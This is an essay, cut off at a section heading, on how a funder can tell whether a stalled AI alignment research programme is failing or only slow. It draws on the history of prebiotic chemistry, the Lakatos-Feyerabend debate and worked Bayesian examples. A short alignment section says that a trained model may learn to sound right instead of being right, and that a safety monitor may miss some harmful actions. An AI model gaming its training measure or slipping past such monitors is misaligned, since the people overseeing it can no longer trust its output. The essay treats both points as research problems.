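# Judging whether a stalled alignment research programme is failing or just slow: lessons from prebiotic chemistry

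## Two fields without a decisive result

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, often through grants and budgets that last a few years and then need renewing. Some lines of work have run for years without answering their main question, which makes it hard for funders to decide whether to renew them. The researchers have published steadily, have partial results, and think they can overcome the remaining difficulties. A critic replies that they thought so at the last renewal too. Both may be right, and the funder still does not know whether another three years would answer the main question or only add more partial results.

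A research programme is a line of work, pursued over years, that is based on a few shared assumptions and a shared way of attacking a problem. A decisive result is one that most informed people, including critics, would accept as settling the programme's main question. The definition includes critics because almost any programme has results that convince its own members. A programme has stalled when people are still working on it but have gone longer without a decisive result than they themselves expected. A group that expected no decisive result before 2050 has therefore not stalled in 2026.

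A stalled programme is slow if its core assumptions are sound and enough further work would bring success. It is failing if no realistic amount of work would achieve its goal because a core assumption is wrong. A core assumption is a claim that the members cannot give up without starting a different programme. Premature abandonment is ending a programme that would have succeeded at an acceptable cost. A funder can therefore be right to stop a slow programme that needs too much more work, even though its assumptions are sound.

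Slow and failing programmes can look alike for a long time. An informative test would tell them apart, meaning one whose outcome would be very different if the core assumption were true than if it were false. Much of what researchers publish does not provide such a test. A success may come from a toy domain, a simplified setting where a method works but may not carry over to the real problem. A negative result, meaning an experiment or proof that something the researchers hoped for does not happen or cannot be done, may rule out the core assumption or only one way of acting on it.

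Chemists who study the origin of life have been unsure since the 1950s whether stalled research programmes in their field are failing or just slow, and their record is long enough to review.

### Prebiotic chemistry

Prebiotic chemistry is the experimental study of reactions on the early Earth that could have led to life. It dates from 1953, when the chemist Stanley Miller passed electric sparks through a mixture of simple gases and obtained amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The Russian biochemist Aleksandr Oparin was already optimistic in 1924, when he predicted that the last barriers between the living and the dead would crumble "very, very soon". *The Future of Origin of Life Research* (Preiner, Asche and colleagues, 2020) quotes the prediction and remarks that it has still not come true.

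A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many proteins, called enzymes, have shapes that let them act as catalysts, which speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. DNA and RNA are chains of nucleotides, each made of a sugar, a phosphate group and one of four bases. In RNA the sugar is ribose and the bases are labelled A, C, G and U. The order of the bases can carry information, as the order of letters does in a word.

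That order can also pass from one chain to another. A pairs with U and C pairs with G, so a strand can act as a template on which loose nucleotides line up and join into a complementary strand. Copying the complement in the same way reproduces the original sequence.

In cells today, DNA stores the sequences for proteins, and RNA helps make proteins from those sequences. But proteins take part in every step, including the copying of DNA. Quanta Magazine's *Did Life Begin in an RNA World?* (2026) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because cells need DNA to make useful proteins and proteins to make DNA.

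RNA became the favourite candidate for the first genetic material because it might both store genetic information and catalyse reactions. In the 1980s researchers found that some RNA molecules are catalysts, and named them ribozymes. RNA could therefore have stood in for DNA and proteins before either existed, in a supposed stage of early life that biologists call the RNA world. Some of the best evidence for it is the ribosome, the structure in which every living cell builds its proteins, because the part that joins amino acids together is made of RNA. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, considers it virtually certain, given how universal the ribosome is, that RNA copying came before proteins with encoded sequences.

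### Genetics first or metabolism first

None of this explains how the RNA got there, and researchers have disagreed about that for decades. The genetics-first school holds that life began when molecules with a sequence started to replicate, because natural selection could then act on the copying errors. Its members also call this view "replication first" or "information first", and "RNA-first" is the version in which the first such molecule was RNA. According to *Evolution from Composome to RNA Replicase*, published in January 2026, replication-first is the majority view, although RNA seems hard to make under prebiotic conditions, may fall apart too easily, and would at first have copied itself with many errors.

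The metabolism-first school holds that life began with a self-sustaining cycle of small molecules, and that genes and cells came later. Metabolism is the network of reactions by which a cell captures energy and uses it to build and break down molecules. Buehler (2026), in *How a Metabolic Spark Could Have Jump-Started Life*, gives the school's core argument that without some self-sustaining reaction to supply energy, nobody can explain how molecules as large and complex as RNA could have formed.

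Both schools start from autocatalysis, a process whose products speed up their own production, as Pross and Pascal (2013) point out in *The origin of life*. One school's autocatalyst is a chain that copies itself, and the other's is a closed network of reactions. Pross and Pascal see no reason why early life could not have needed both. Bartlett and Wong (2023), in *Emergence, Construction, or Unlikely?*, go further and think the question of which came first is probably artificial. Any molecule that replicates needs energy and parts from somewhere, which is already a crude metabolism, and any network that promotes its own growth is already reproducing in a crude sense. Preiner and colleagues, a group of 25 who wrote after a meeting for early-career researchers, suspect that the long division between the schools has held the field back.

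### The question in late 2026

Attempts to reconcile the two sides have not ended the argument. In May 2026 Kahana attacked the majority view in *The RNA-First Fallacy*, and in September Higgs defended it in the same journal. Kahana accepts that RNA came early but disputes that life began with it. Kahana argues that lifeless chemistry produces an enormous variety of molecules with nothing to favour nucleotides over the rest, and that experiments starting from pure RNA ingredients show only that RNA was possible, not that it was likely. Kahana would look instead to mixed assemblies of molecules, such as tiny clusters of fatty molecules that might keep roughly the same composition as they grow and divide.

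In the same paper, Kahana complains that RNA-first researchers treat the weaknesses of their hypothesis as engineering problems to solve, when they should be asking whether the hypothesis is true. Researchers would behave this way whether their programme was slow or failing.

Higgs breaks the RNA case into steps and grades the evidence for each one. "Very Strong" evidence is already beyond reasonable doubt, "Strong" evidence is good but leaves significant questions, and "Weak" evidence leaves important points unclear.

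| Step in the case for RNA | Higgs's grade |
|---|---|
| RNA copying came before encoded proteins | Very Strong |
| RNA served early on as both gene and catalyst | Very Strong |
| Chemistry on the early Earth could supply RNA | Strong |
| RNA can replicate without enzymes or ribozymes | Strong |
| Ribozymes can copy RNA | Very Strong |
| Working ribozymes are common enough to arise by chance | Very Strong |
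| Natural selection could favour ribozymes | Very Strong |
| RNA copying helps explain how metabolism began | Strong |
| RNA copying explains why life uses one of two mirror-image forms of its molecules | Strong |
| Why RNA won out over similar molecules | Weak |
| How RNA came to make proteins | Weak |

Higgs says these are one advocate's personal grades and, as a physicist, calls the judgement on the chemistry of making RNA second-hand. The grades also apply to each step separately, but a working theory has to join the steps. Higgs reports a large gap here, because nobody has clearly shown RNA replicating over many generations without enzymes or ribozymes. The theory needs this kind of replication before the first copying ribozyme can appear.

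The rival view also has a gap. Kahana calls the experimental evidence for self-sustaining sets of small molecules scarce. Higgs calls its absence a major weakness of metabolism-first theories, but does say in advance that demonstrating a complete cycle running on small molecules alone would greatly strengthen them.

Even if all these experiments worked, researchers might still not know how life began, because the event left no fossils. According to Preiner and colleagues, the oldest undisputed fossils show only that life existed before 3.35 billion years ago. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) notes that later evolution may also have erased traces of the early stages. Pross and Pascal therefore split the problem into two questions. The first is historical: which molecules reacted, where, and in what order. They expect that much of this will never be known. The second is what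 principles allow lifeless matter to become living matter, which experiments can address.

Martin (2011) argues in *Early evolution without a tree of life* that even a laboratory reactor that turned chemicals into living bacteria would not prove that our own ancestors arose that way. The chemist Albert Eschenmoser, quoted in *Prebiotic Chemistry* (2013), drew the practical conclusion that the origin of life cannot be discovered and "has to be re-invented".

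Solé, Kempes and Stepney (2025), in *Origins of life*, are more hopeful about reconstructing the distant past, because cosmologists have worked out in detail what happened just after the Big Bang. The science writer Philip Ball rejects that comparison in an essay for *Chemistry World*. He argues that the early universe left little room for accident, whereas life might have started in many different ways, depending on circumstances we know little about. Ball seems right, at least on the historical question, because cosmologists can still measure radiation left over from the early universe, while chemists have no comparable evidence from the early Earth.

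In 1974 Miller and the chemist Leslie Orgel opened a book on the origin of life by admitting that "we do not know how life began". Scoles (2026), in *Will we ever know how life began?*, reports that a 2020 review found this was still true. Bartlett and Wong ask whether, if it were still true in 200 years, anyone would admit defeat or researchers would keep finding new places to look. They suspect it hardly matters, because the search produces useful findings along the way. It does matter to a funder who needs an answer by a certain date.

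### Alignment

Alignment is a younger field, and its difficulty begins with how developers build AI systems. They train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The system is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs score well on some measure, such as how well it predicts text or how much human raters like its answers. The measure is a stand-in for what the developers want. If raters reward convincing answers, a network may learn to be right or only to sound right, and both will score equally well as long as the raters cannot tell the difference.

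Good behaviour in tests is therefore only part of what alignment researchers want. They also want grounds for expecting a system to keep doing what people intend in untested situations, including ones where the system is more capable than the people checking its work. The field has several competing programmes because researchers disagree about where such grounds could come from. Two programmes look for a mathematical theory, in the belief that testing alone can never cover enough cases. A third uses sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting the activity inside a network into separate pieces that researchers hope will match recognisable concepts. This approach assumes that the inside of a network can be divided into pieces a person can understand. In a fourth programme, debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Its supporters are betting that the judge can identify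 the better argument on a question the judge could not have answered alone.

Few of these programmes have a criterion for success that supporters and critics agree on. One reason is that "intend" is ambiguous, since users and developers can want different things, and what a person asks for may not be what that person would want on reflection. Another is that the failures many researchers worry about most would come from systems more capable than today's, so a method that works now may have been shown to work only in a toy domain. Success can also be a matter of degree. If a monitoring method catches nine out of ten harmful actions, whether that is enough depends on how much harm the missed one causes.

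### What the two fields have in common

Origin-of-life researchers have the same trouble saying what would count as finished. Solé and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of life, and *A Strategy for Origins of Life Research* (2015) acknowledges that different approaches have somewhat different goals. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (2026) summarises a scheme by the philosopher Christophe Malaterre and colleagues that separates three questions about an explanation: whether the change from non-living to living matter could happen naturally, whether the account fits what we know of the early Earth, and how closely the result resembles life as we know it. An experiment could do well on the first question but badly on the second.

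Both fields have accumulated partial results without reaching an answer. Bartlett and Wong point out that even if chemists learned to make every important molecule of life, that might not be enough to produce life, since a sterilised sample of bacteria already contains most of those molecules and nobody expects it to come alive. Similarly, an alignment researcher can have a method that passes test after test without any agreement on how many passes, or which ones, would make a system safe to rely on. Both fields also have rival schools, so one group may see a result as progress while another considers it irrelevant.

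Three programmes in prebiotic chemistry have histories long enough to compare with the four from alignment. In the oldest, which grew out of Miller's experiment, chemists tried to make the building blocks of life from gases that might have been in the early atmosphere. In another, they tried to make nucleotides, the units of RNA, from simple starting materials. The third is the search for a ribozyme that can copy RNA, including itself.

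## What years without a result can show

Chemists have been trying to recreate the steps towards life since 1953, and at any point since then a critic could have asked whether they had waited long enough. Philosophers of science debated that question for science in general in the 1960s and 1970s, and one of them proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories.

### Core assumptions and the protective belt

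Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can say which observation would refute it, and that they should drop the theory once they make that observation. The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) that real scientists "have thick skins" and don't behave this way. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly explain the moon's motion. They kept the theory and continued trying to explain the motion.

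Lakatos thought they were right, and explained why by dividing a programme into two parts. The "hard core" is its central assumptions, which for Newton's programme were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. An astronomer can't predict what will be in the sky tonight from these laws alone, but also needs the positions and masses of the planets, the way the atmosphere bends light, and many other auxiliary hypotheses. Lakatos called these the "protective belt", because when a prediction fails, researchers change something in the belt and leave the core alone.

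Keeping a theory and adding an assumption to explain a failed prediction sometimes works very well. In the 1840s Uranus was not following its calculated path, so astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, worked out where that planet would have to be, and found Neptune. They also supposed that an unseen planet explained a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but there was none. Einstein's theory of relativity eventually explained the discrepancy, and physicists gave up the core of Newton's theory. The assumption was equally reasonable in both cases, and astronomers could not have known beforehand which would turn out well.

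Researchers in every programme protect its core, so Lakatos used prediction to tell good programmes from bad ones. A programme is progressive if its successive theories predict things that nobody would otherwise have expected, and some of these predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did, after he and Newton had died. A programme is degenerating if its new theories predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing. Lakatos gave Marxism as an example. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. When it came in Russia instead, they explained the failure afterwards.

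Lakatos later accepted an amendment from a colleague, Elie Zahar, that a known fact can still count as a new prediction if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. Mercury's orbit is an example. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in it for decades before general relativity explained it, but Einstein had built the theory to solve other problems.

Some programmes, especially mathematical ones, make few predictions about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes how Lakatos judged one of these, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of evidence. Carnap began by asking how facts can support scientific theories, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The programme looked busy because its members kept solving problems, but more and more of these were problems they had created while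 working on the original one. A funder can look for this pattern without waiting for an experiment.

### "Why not wait a little longer?"

Lakatos thought that a research programme could take decades to start making successful predictions, and that a degenerating one could recover. In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. The shift was too small for the instruments of the time, and astronomers first measured it in 1838, nearly three centuries later.

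In 1974 Urbach, a member of Lakatos's circle, argued with Lakatos's help that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the rival programme explaining them by heredity. That judgement lasted less than fifteen years. In 1987 James Flynn reported massive rises in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain those rises, and the environmental programme overtook its rival.

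Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that standards like these are of practical use only with a time limit. Otherwise nobody knows when to apply them, because what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. But any limit invites the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" and exposes Lakatos to the complaint he had made against Popper, that the rule kills good theories too early.

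In a reply included in the posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) accused Feyerabend of confusing a judgement on a programme's record with advice about what to do next. A researcher may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as the researcher admits how badly it has done. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", Lakatos wrote, but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. Lakatos added that journals should refuse such a researcher's papers and research foundations should refuse to fund the work. In a footnote, Lakatos conceded that people may dispute these decisions, that making them takes common sense, and that there should be a way to appeal.

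This is a good answer for a researcher who is risking only their own time. It does not help a funder much, because a funder who refuses money has to do so on a particular date. If journals and foundations act on the judgement, they will sometimes end a programme that would have recovered, but if nobody acts on it, Feyerabend can say that in practice anything goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no developed answer to this dilemma in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend, and describes the problem as still open.

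### Branahl's third category

Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, tries to escape the dilemma by adding a category. Progressive and degenerating programmes both have evidence coming in, which favours them or counts against them. In a stagnant programme the theorists carry on but no evidence arrives, so nobody can judge it either way. Branahl sets four conditions:

- **No empirical progress.** The programme has gone so long without any that its own members see this as a problem.
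- **No rival doing better.** If a competitor were making progress, the programme would be degenerating by comparison.
- **Limits outside the programme's control.** The necessary experiment is beyond present technology or money, or perhaps beyond human intelligence.
- **Enough value to continue.** The question matters too much for the field to drop it.

A stagnant programme in this sense is one kind of stalled programme, since researchers can also stall when nothing outside is stopping them. Branahl's main example is from particle physics. Some theories predict particles that would appear only at energies of around 10^15 gigaelectronvolts, while today's colliders reach roughly 10^4 and a proposed successor might reach 10^5 in about forty years. The correct theory may already have been published, but physicists would be unable to tell that it was correct.

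Branahl does not claim to have found the missing time limit, conceding that "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins". Branahl relies instead on each discipline's rough sense of how long is too long, but that is usually what supporters and critics of a stalled programme disagree about.

The condition about outside limits has a worse problem. Branahl counts a programme as stagnant only if its approach is correct and its problem is real, because a programme with wrong basic assumptions is degenerating even if it has no rivals. A funder would therefore have to know that the core assumptions are sound before applying the label, and would then have little use for it. Branahl also allows several stagnant programmes to work on the same problem, as string theory and loop quantum gravity do, while accepting that only one of them could have a sound core. Some stagnant programmes are then unsound,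 so researchers cannot infer from the label that their approach is promising, as Branahl hopes they can. Branahl's account of value is also somewhat circular, because it counts regular approval of new funding as a sign of value, which doesn't help someone deciding whether to approve new funding.

The new category doesn't help with the question a funder most wants answered, but it does make people ask why there is no result. If nobody has been able to do the experiment, the lack of a result is very weak evidence about the theory. Branahl mentions the origin of life as a puzzle that goes beyond the strict definition, and it does fit badly, because the genetics-first and metabolism-first schools still compete and chemists can test many of their ideas in an ordinary laboratory. Decades without a decisive result should therefore count for something in that field, and how much is a question about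 probability.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Let p be the chance, before any work starts, that a programme is sound, meaning that its core assumptions are right and enough work would bring success. Let S(t) be the chance that a sound programme would still have no decisive result after t years. An unsound programme never succeeds, so for now assume that it is certain to have no result. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

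chance that the programme is sound, given t years without a result = pS(t) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a funder supports 1,000 programmes and half of them are sound, so p = 0.5. Suppose also that a sound programme has the same chance of succeeding each year, however long it has already run. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and S(t) = e^(−t/m), where m is the mean wait and e is about 2.718.

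If the mean wait for a result is 10 years, about 37% of sound programmes still have none after 10 years. That leaves 184 sound programmes among the 684 without a result, so the chance that a given one is sound has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.27. If the mean wait is 50 years, about 82% of sound programmes still have no result after 10 years. They make up 409 of the 909 without one, so the chance has fallen only to about 0.45.

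A funder with a deadline also wants to know the chance of a result in the next five years, which is the chance that the programme is sound multiplied by the chance that a sound programme would succeed in that time. After 10 years without a result, that chance is about 0.11 for the ten-year programme and 0.04 for the fifty-year one. The fifty-year programme is less likely to deliver by the deadline even though it is more likely to be sound.

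| Years without a result | Chance it is sound (mean wait 10 years) | Chance of a result in the next 5 years | Chance it is sound (mean wait 50 years) | Chance of a result in the next 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

After about 23 years without a result, the fifty-year programme becomes the better bet, even for a five-year deadline. By then most of the sound ten-year programmes would have finished, so the ones still running are mostly unsound.

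Feyerabend was right that no particular year without a result proves a programme has failed, since the chance that it is sound shrinks without ever reaching zero. But a funder can now partly answer "why not wait a little longer?" by comparing the chance of a result in another five years with what the same money could achieve elsewhere.

The answer depends heavily on the mean wait, and Feyerabend's question can arise again here. Members who expected a result in about ten years may say after ten years that fifty was always more realistic. If the funder accepts this, the chance that the programme is sound rises from 0.27 to 0.45, even though nobody has discovered anything. Sometimes the new figure is better, because people learn how hard a problem is by working on it. The funder can guard against wishful revisions by asking for the expected wait at the start and recording the answer.

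A funder who does not know whether the mean wait is 10 or 50 years can start by treating the two as equally likely. After 10 years without a result, the chance that the programme is sound is about 0.37. If it is sound, the probability that the mean wait is 50 years has risen to about 0.69. The lack of a result has therefore made success less likely and lengthened the expected wait if the programme is sound. The chance of a result in the next five years is about 0.07.

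Supporters and critics can follow the same arithmetic and still disagree. Suppose a workable programme takes ten years on average to produce a result. After ten years without one, a supporter who began with a 0.9 probability that the programme can work would be at about 0.77, while a critic who began at 0.2 would be at about 0.08. Neither has made a mistake. They still disagree because they started far apart, and ten years without a result is not enough evidence to bring them together.

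In some fields, unsound programmes can also reach a decisive result, and years without one are then weaker evidence against the programmes that remain. In mathematics, for example, someone may end a programme by proving that its goal is impossible. Suppose that half of the unsound programmes would have ended this way within 10 years. Then 250 of them remain beside the 184 sound ones, and the chance that a remaining programme is sound is about 0.42, rather than the 0.27 we get by assuming that unsound programmes never reach a decisive result.

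### Effort and calendar years

So far t has stood for years, but progress depends on how much work is done in those years. Suppose the ten-year mean wait assumes a full-sized team, and the programme has had only a tenth of one. After ten calendar years, it has had the equivalent of one year of the full team's work. The chance that it is sound is then about 0.48, barely below its starting value, whereas counting calendar years would give 0.27. When work gets faster, as it has in mathematics with the help of AI, counting calendar years can instead make the estimate too high, because a year without a result then represents more failed attempts than it used to.

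Effort is harder to measure than years. Researchers' working time is a reasonable start, though in some fields the number of experiments or the amount of computing may be better. The number of published papers is a poor measure. Branahl cites work by Chu and Evans suggesting that a field which publishes too many papers a year can stagnate, because readers no longer have the attention to take in new ideas.

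The effort must also have been capable of producing the result. Astronomers before the nineteenth century could have looked for the yearly shift of the stars every clear night without finding it, because their instruments were not good enough. In such a case S(t) stays close to 1 however long people look, so the formula leaves p nearly unchanged. Branahl's idea is therefore partly sound, because a funder should not change their view of a programme when outside limits block every useful test.

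Few programmes are blocked so completely. Usually some of the work could have produced a decisive result, and only that work counts towards t. The rest might be preparation, such as building equipment. Supporters have an interest in describing past work as preparation, so it helps if they say in advance when the preparation will end.

### What one failed test is worth

A failed test can reveal more than several years without a result, but it can also reveal almost nothing. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, explain why, using a point that the physicist Pierre Duhem made in 1906. Researchers can derive a prediction from a core assumption only by combining it with auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, they know that the core assumption or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is wrong, but not which.

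Doerig and colleagues work in a programme that uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics point out that adversarial attacks, inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network, cause errors that people do not make. Some conclude that the networks are useless as models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues conclude that today's networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision more robust, and that researchers should look for it. Both conclusions are logically possible, and to choose between them one has to ask how likely the failure would have been if the programme's core assumptions were sound.

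Suppose, again only as an illustration, that half of 1,000 programmes are sound and all of them face the same test. A sound programme fails it 20% of the time, through bad luck or a faulty auxiliary hypothesis, and an unsound one fails it 95% of the time. Then 100 sound programmes and 475 unsound ones fail. The test is informative because failing it lowers a programme's chance of being sound from 0.5 to about 0.17.

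Suppose the test is so difficult that even a sound programme fails it 80% of the time. The failures then consist of 400 sound programmes and 475 unsound ones, so the chance that a programme that fails is sound falls only to about 0.46. About nine such failures would lower that chance as much as one failure of the better test, provided the nine were independent. A laboratory that uses the same impure chemical nine times learns roughly as much as it would have from using it once.

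The difficult test is still worth running, because passing it would be strong evidence that a programme is sound. Only 100 sound programmes and 25 unsound ones would pass, so a pass raises the chance that a programme is sound from 0.5 to 0.8. But a researcher who tries something very ambitious and fails gives critics little evidence against the programme.

Tests in a toy domain often have the opposite fault. If 90% of sound programmes pass, but so do 70% of unsound ones because the setting is easy, a pass raises the chance that a programme is sound only from 0.5 to about 0.56. Passes that all come from similar easy settings are no more independent than the nine failures with the impure chemical, even though a long list of them can look like steady progress.

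Researchers can often make a test more informative by checking the auxiliary hypotheses separately. A chemist whose reaction yields nothing can use the same apparatus and chemicals to run a reaction known to work. If that also fails, the problem is probably in the equipment or materials. If it works, the chemist has ruled out some other explanations for the original failure, which is then stronger evidence against the idea being tested.

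The same reasoning explains why Lakatos cared so much about new predictions, although he distrusted attempts to attach probabilities to theories and would not have put it this way. Researchers can usually adjust a theory to fit facts they already know, even if its core is false, so a good fit is weak evidence that the core is sound. But a theory with a false core would have been very unlikely to predict the right date for a comet's return.

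The experiment doesn't measure any of these percentages. Somebody has to estimate how often a sound programme would fail the test, and it is best to do this before the test, when supporters don't yet know which estimate would help their case. After a failure, they can nearly always find a reason why a sound programme would have failed too.

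## Chemistry: the 1953 spark experiment and the problem of scale

It can be easy to set a sensible time limit for a single experiment, even though Feyerabend doubted that anyone could set one for a research programme. In September 1952 Stanley Miller, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, asked the chemist Harold Urey to let him try making organic compounds, the carbon-based molecules of living things, in an imitation of the early atmosphere. Urey had suggested the idea in a lecture, but he thought it too risky for a student and proposed measuring the thallium in meteorites instead. According to *Stanley L. Miller* (Bada and Lazcano, 2012), Urey gave in on condition that Miller would stop if there were no signs of success within a year. Each run took only days, so a year left time for many attempts. Miller submitted a paper in February 1953.

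### Gases, spark and water

Urey believed that the early atmosphere was "reducing", meaning rich in hydrogen and hydrogen-rich gases, with almost no oxygen. Miller imitated this atmosphere in a closed glass loop, which he described in *A Production of Amino Acids Under Possible Primitive Earth Conditions* (1953). He put 200 millilitres of water in one flask, pumped out the air, and let in methane, ammonia and hydrogen in the ratio 2:2:1, at a total pressure of about two-thirds of an atmosphere.

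When he boiled the water, steam rose into a five-litre flask, where it mixed with the gases and flowed past a continuous electric spark. A condenser cooled the steam back into water, which carried any new compounds down to the boiling flask, and the cycle started again. The boiling flask represented the ocean, the five-litre flask represented the atmosphere, and the spark represented lightning.

The water was pink after a day, and deep red and cloudy after a week. To find out what was in it, Miller put some on paper, let solvents carry the different compounds different distances, and compared the spots with those of known amino acids. Glycine and two forms of alanine matched well. Two more, aspartic acid and α-aminobutyric acid, left spots so faint that he was less sure of them. The total yield was a few milligrams. Miller argued that microbes could not have made the amino acids, because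 the water had boiled throughout the run and he had poisoned it with mercuric chloride before the analysis.

The spark doesn't make amino acids directly. Pianowski (2026), in *Approaching life in a test tube with prebiotic chemistry*, describes two phases. In the first, the spark breaks the gas molecules into reactive fragments, which recombine into hydrogen cyanide and aldehydes, a family of small molecules of which formaldehyde is the simplest. In the second, these react with ammonia in the water. Chemists call this the Strecker reaction, after Adolph Strecker, who used it to make alanine in 1850. For glycine it goes as follows:

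CH₂O + HCN + NH₃ → NH₂CH₂CN + H₂O

NH₂CH₂CN + 2 H₂O → NH₂CH₂COOH + NH₃

Formaldehyde, hydrogen cyanide and ammonia combine to form an aminonitrile, which water then converts into glycine. Other aldehydes give other amino acids.

Miller had good evidence for this route. If hydrogen cyanide reacts with an aldehyde without ammonia, the result is a hydroxy acid instead of an amino acid, and Miller found hydroxy acids corresponding to many of his amino acids. He also sampled the water during a run and showed that cyanide and aldehydes were forming. Other laboratories soon repeated the experiment and found that nothing happened without a source of energy.

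### What one step could promise

*Time* and *Newsweek* reported the results in November 1952, before Miller had submitted his paper (Lazcano and Bada, 2003, *The 1953 Stanley L. Miller Experiment*). Some commentators expected scientists to create living organisms in the laboratory soon. Nearly forty years later, Miller told the journalist John Horgan about a prediction from that time that scientists would "surely" know how life began within 25 years. "Well, 25 years have come and gone," Miller said. Horgan reports in *Stanley Miller and the Quest to Understand Life's Beginning* that Miller was still optimistic but admitted the problem had turned out to be harder than he or anyone else had imagined.

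Miller's result could not support a forecast like that, because it was evidence about only one step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting from gases to a living cell takes five steps, and that a chemist gives each an independent 50% chance of working the way chemists propose. The chance that all five work is about 3%. If an experiment shows that the first step works, the chance rises to about 6%. The chemist is right to be excited, since the chance has doubled, but the proposed account will still probably fail at one of the other four steps. If the chemist had already been 90% sure of the first step, the chance would have risen only from 5.6% to 6.3%.

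Real steps are not completely independent. Hydrogen cyanide forms in Miller's flask, and in 1960 the biochemist Joan Oró used it to make adenine, one of the bases in RNA. Miller's success was some reason to be hopeful about the bases too, but it was very little evidence of how small molecules might join into long chains, or how a chain might start to copy itself. The biologist Lynn Margulis told Horgan that the smallest bacterium is much more like a person than like one of Miller's mixtures.

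### The atmosphere objection

Geologists later turned against Urey's atmosphere. *Impact-induced amino acid formation on Hadean Earth and Noachian Mars* dates the change to around 1980, when researchers began to favour an atmosphere of mostly carbon dioxide and nitrogen. Most still do, though many think it also contained small amounts of hydrogen, methane or carbon monoxide.

This is a problem because the Strecker reaction needs hydrogen cyanide. *Towards RNA life on Early Earth* (2022) explains that methane forms it easily, but carbon dioxide has to lose its oxygen first, which takes a lot of energy. Two months before Miller submitted his paper, Kenneth Wilde and colleagues had sent the same journal a report that passing an electric arc through carbon dioxide and water produced nothing interesting, not even formaldehyde. In 1953 this result supported Miller and Urey's view that the gases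 had to be reducing. After geologists changed their minds about the atmosphere, it counted against the idea that lightning had made life's building blocks.

Later experiments with carbon dioxide and nitrogen found very few amino acids, partly because the chemists' analysis destroyed some of them. In these gases the spark also produces nitrites and nitrates, which make the water acidic and so hinder the Strecker reaction. These compounds also destroy amino acids when chemists treat the sample with acid, a standard step for converting half-finished products into amino acids. In reruns published in 2008, chemists added calcium carbonate to neutralise the water and vitamin C to protect the amino acids during the analysis. They recovered several hundred times as much amino acid as earlier experimenters had. *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* concludes that a neutral atmosphere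 may have been a more important source of amino acids than people had thought.

This illustrates Duhem's point about failed predictions. The earlier experiments tested both the gases and the assumption that the analysis left the amino acids intact, and that assumption was wrong.

The reruns only partly answer the objection. An ancient ocean is unlikely to have contained vitamin C, and when the same chemists tried iron minerals instead, pyrite raised the recovery about tenfold and iron sulfate only about twofold. In 2025, *The Origin of the Feedstock Molecules for Life on the Hadean Earth* still described the intermediates and reaction pathways in a carbon dioxide atmosphere as unknown.

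Another possibility is that Miller's gases were present for a while. *Formation of Amino Acids and Carboxylic Acids in Weakly Reducing Planetary Atmospheres* cites work suggesting that giant impacts could have produced a methane-containing atmosphere that lasted about 15 million years. But nobody has established how much of these gases the impacts supplied.

### Old vials and a meteorite

Shortly before Miller died in 2007, boxes of dried residue from his 1950s experiments turned up in his laboratory. Bada, Lazcano and their colleagues analysed the residues with modern instruments. Some came from a version of the apparatus that shot a jet of steam into the spark, rather like a volcanic eruption. Miller had reported in 1953 that this version produced less than the standard design, but Bada's team found a much wider variety of amino acids in its residues.

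Other samples came from a 1958 experiment with hydrogen sulfide, and Miller had apparently never analysed them. They contained 23 amino acids, including six with sulfur. Miller's chemistry had therefore worked better than he knew. The reanalysis doesn't answer the objection about the atmosphere, though, because the 1958 gases also included methane and ammonia.

A meteorite that fell near Murchison in Australia in 1969 helps more. In the early 1970s Miller and his collaborators repeated the spark experiment with an automatic analyser and found 33 amino acids, including over half of the 20 common in proteins. The relative amounts were similar to those in the meteorite, which suggests that the Strecker reaction had also taken place somewhere in the early solar system. Miller had not designed the 1953 experiment to explain the meteorite, so this is the kind of success that Lakatos and Zahar thought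 should count in a programme's favour. Meteorites can pick up contamination after they land, but samples that spacecraft have since brought back from the asteroids Ryugu and Bennu also contain amino acids.

Chemists can therefore be confident that many of life's small molecules form easily without life. Some would have reached the Earth from space whatever its atmosphere was like. Chemists are far less certain how much of this material collected in any one place, and Lazcano and Bada think it unclear whether the early Earth could have made enough different kinds of molecules.

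None of this explains how amino acids became proteins. Two amino acids have to give up a molecule of water to join, which is difficult when they are surrounded by water. The spark also makes equal amounts of the left-handed and right-handed forms of each amino acid, while living things build proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones.

### Bains's toy domains

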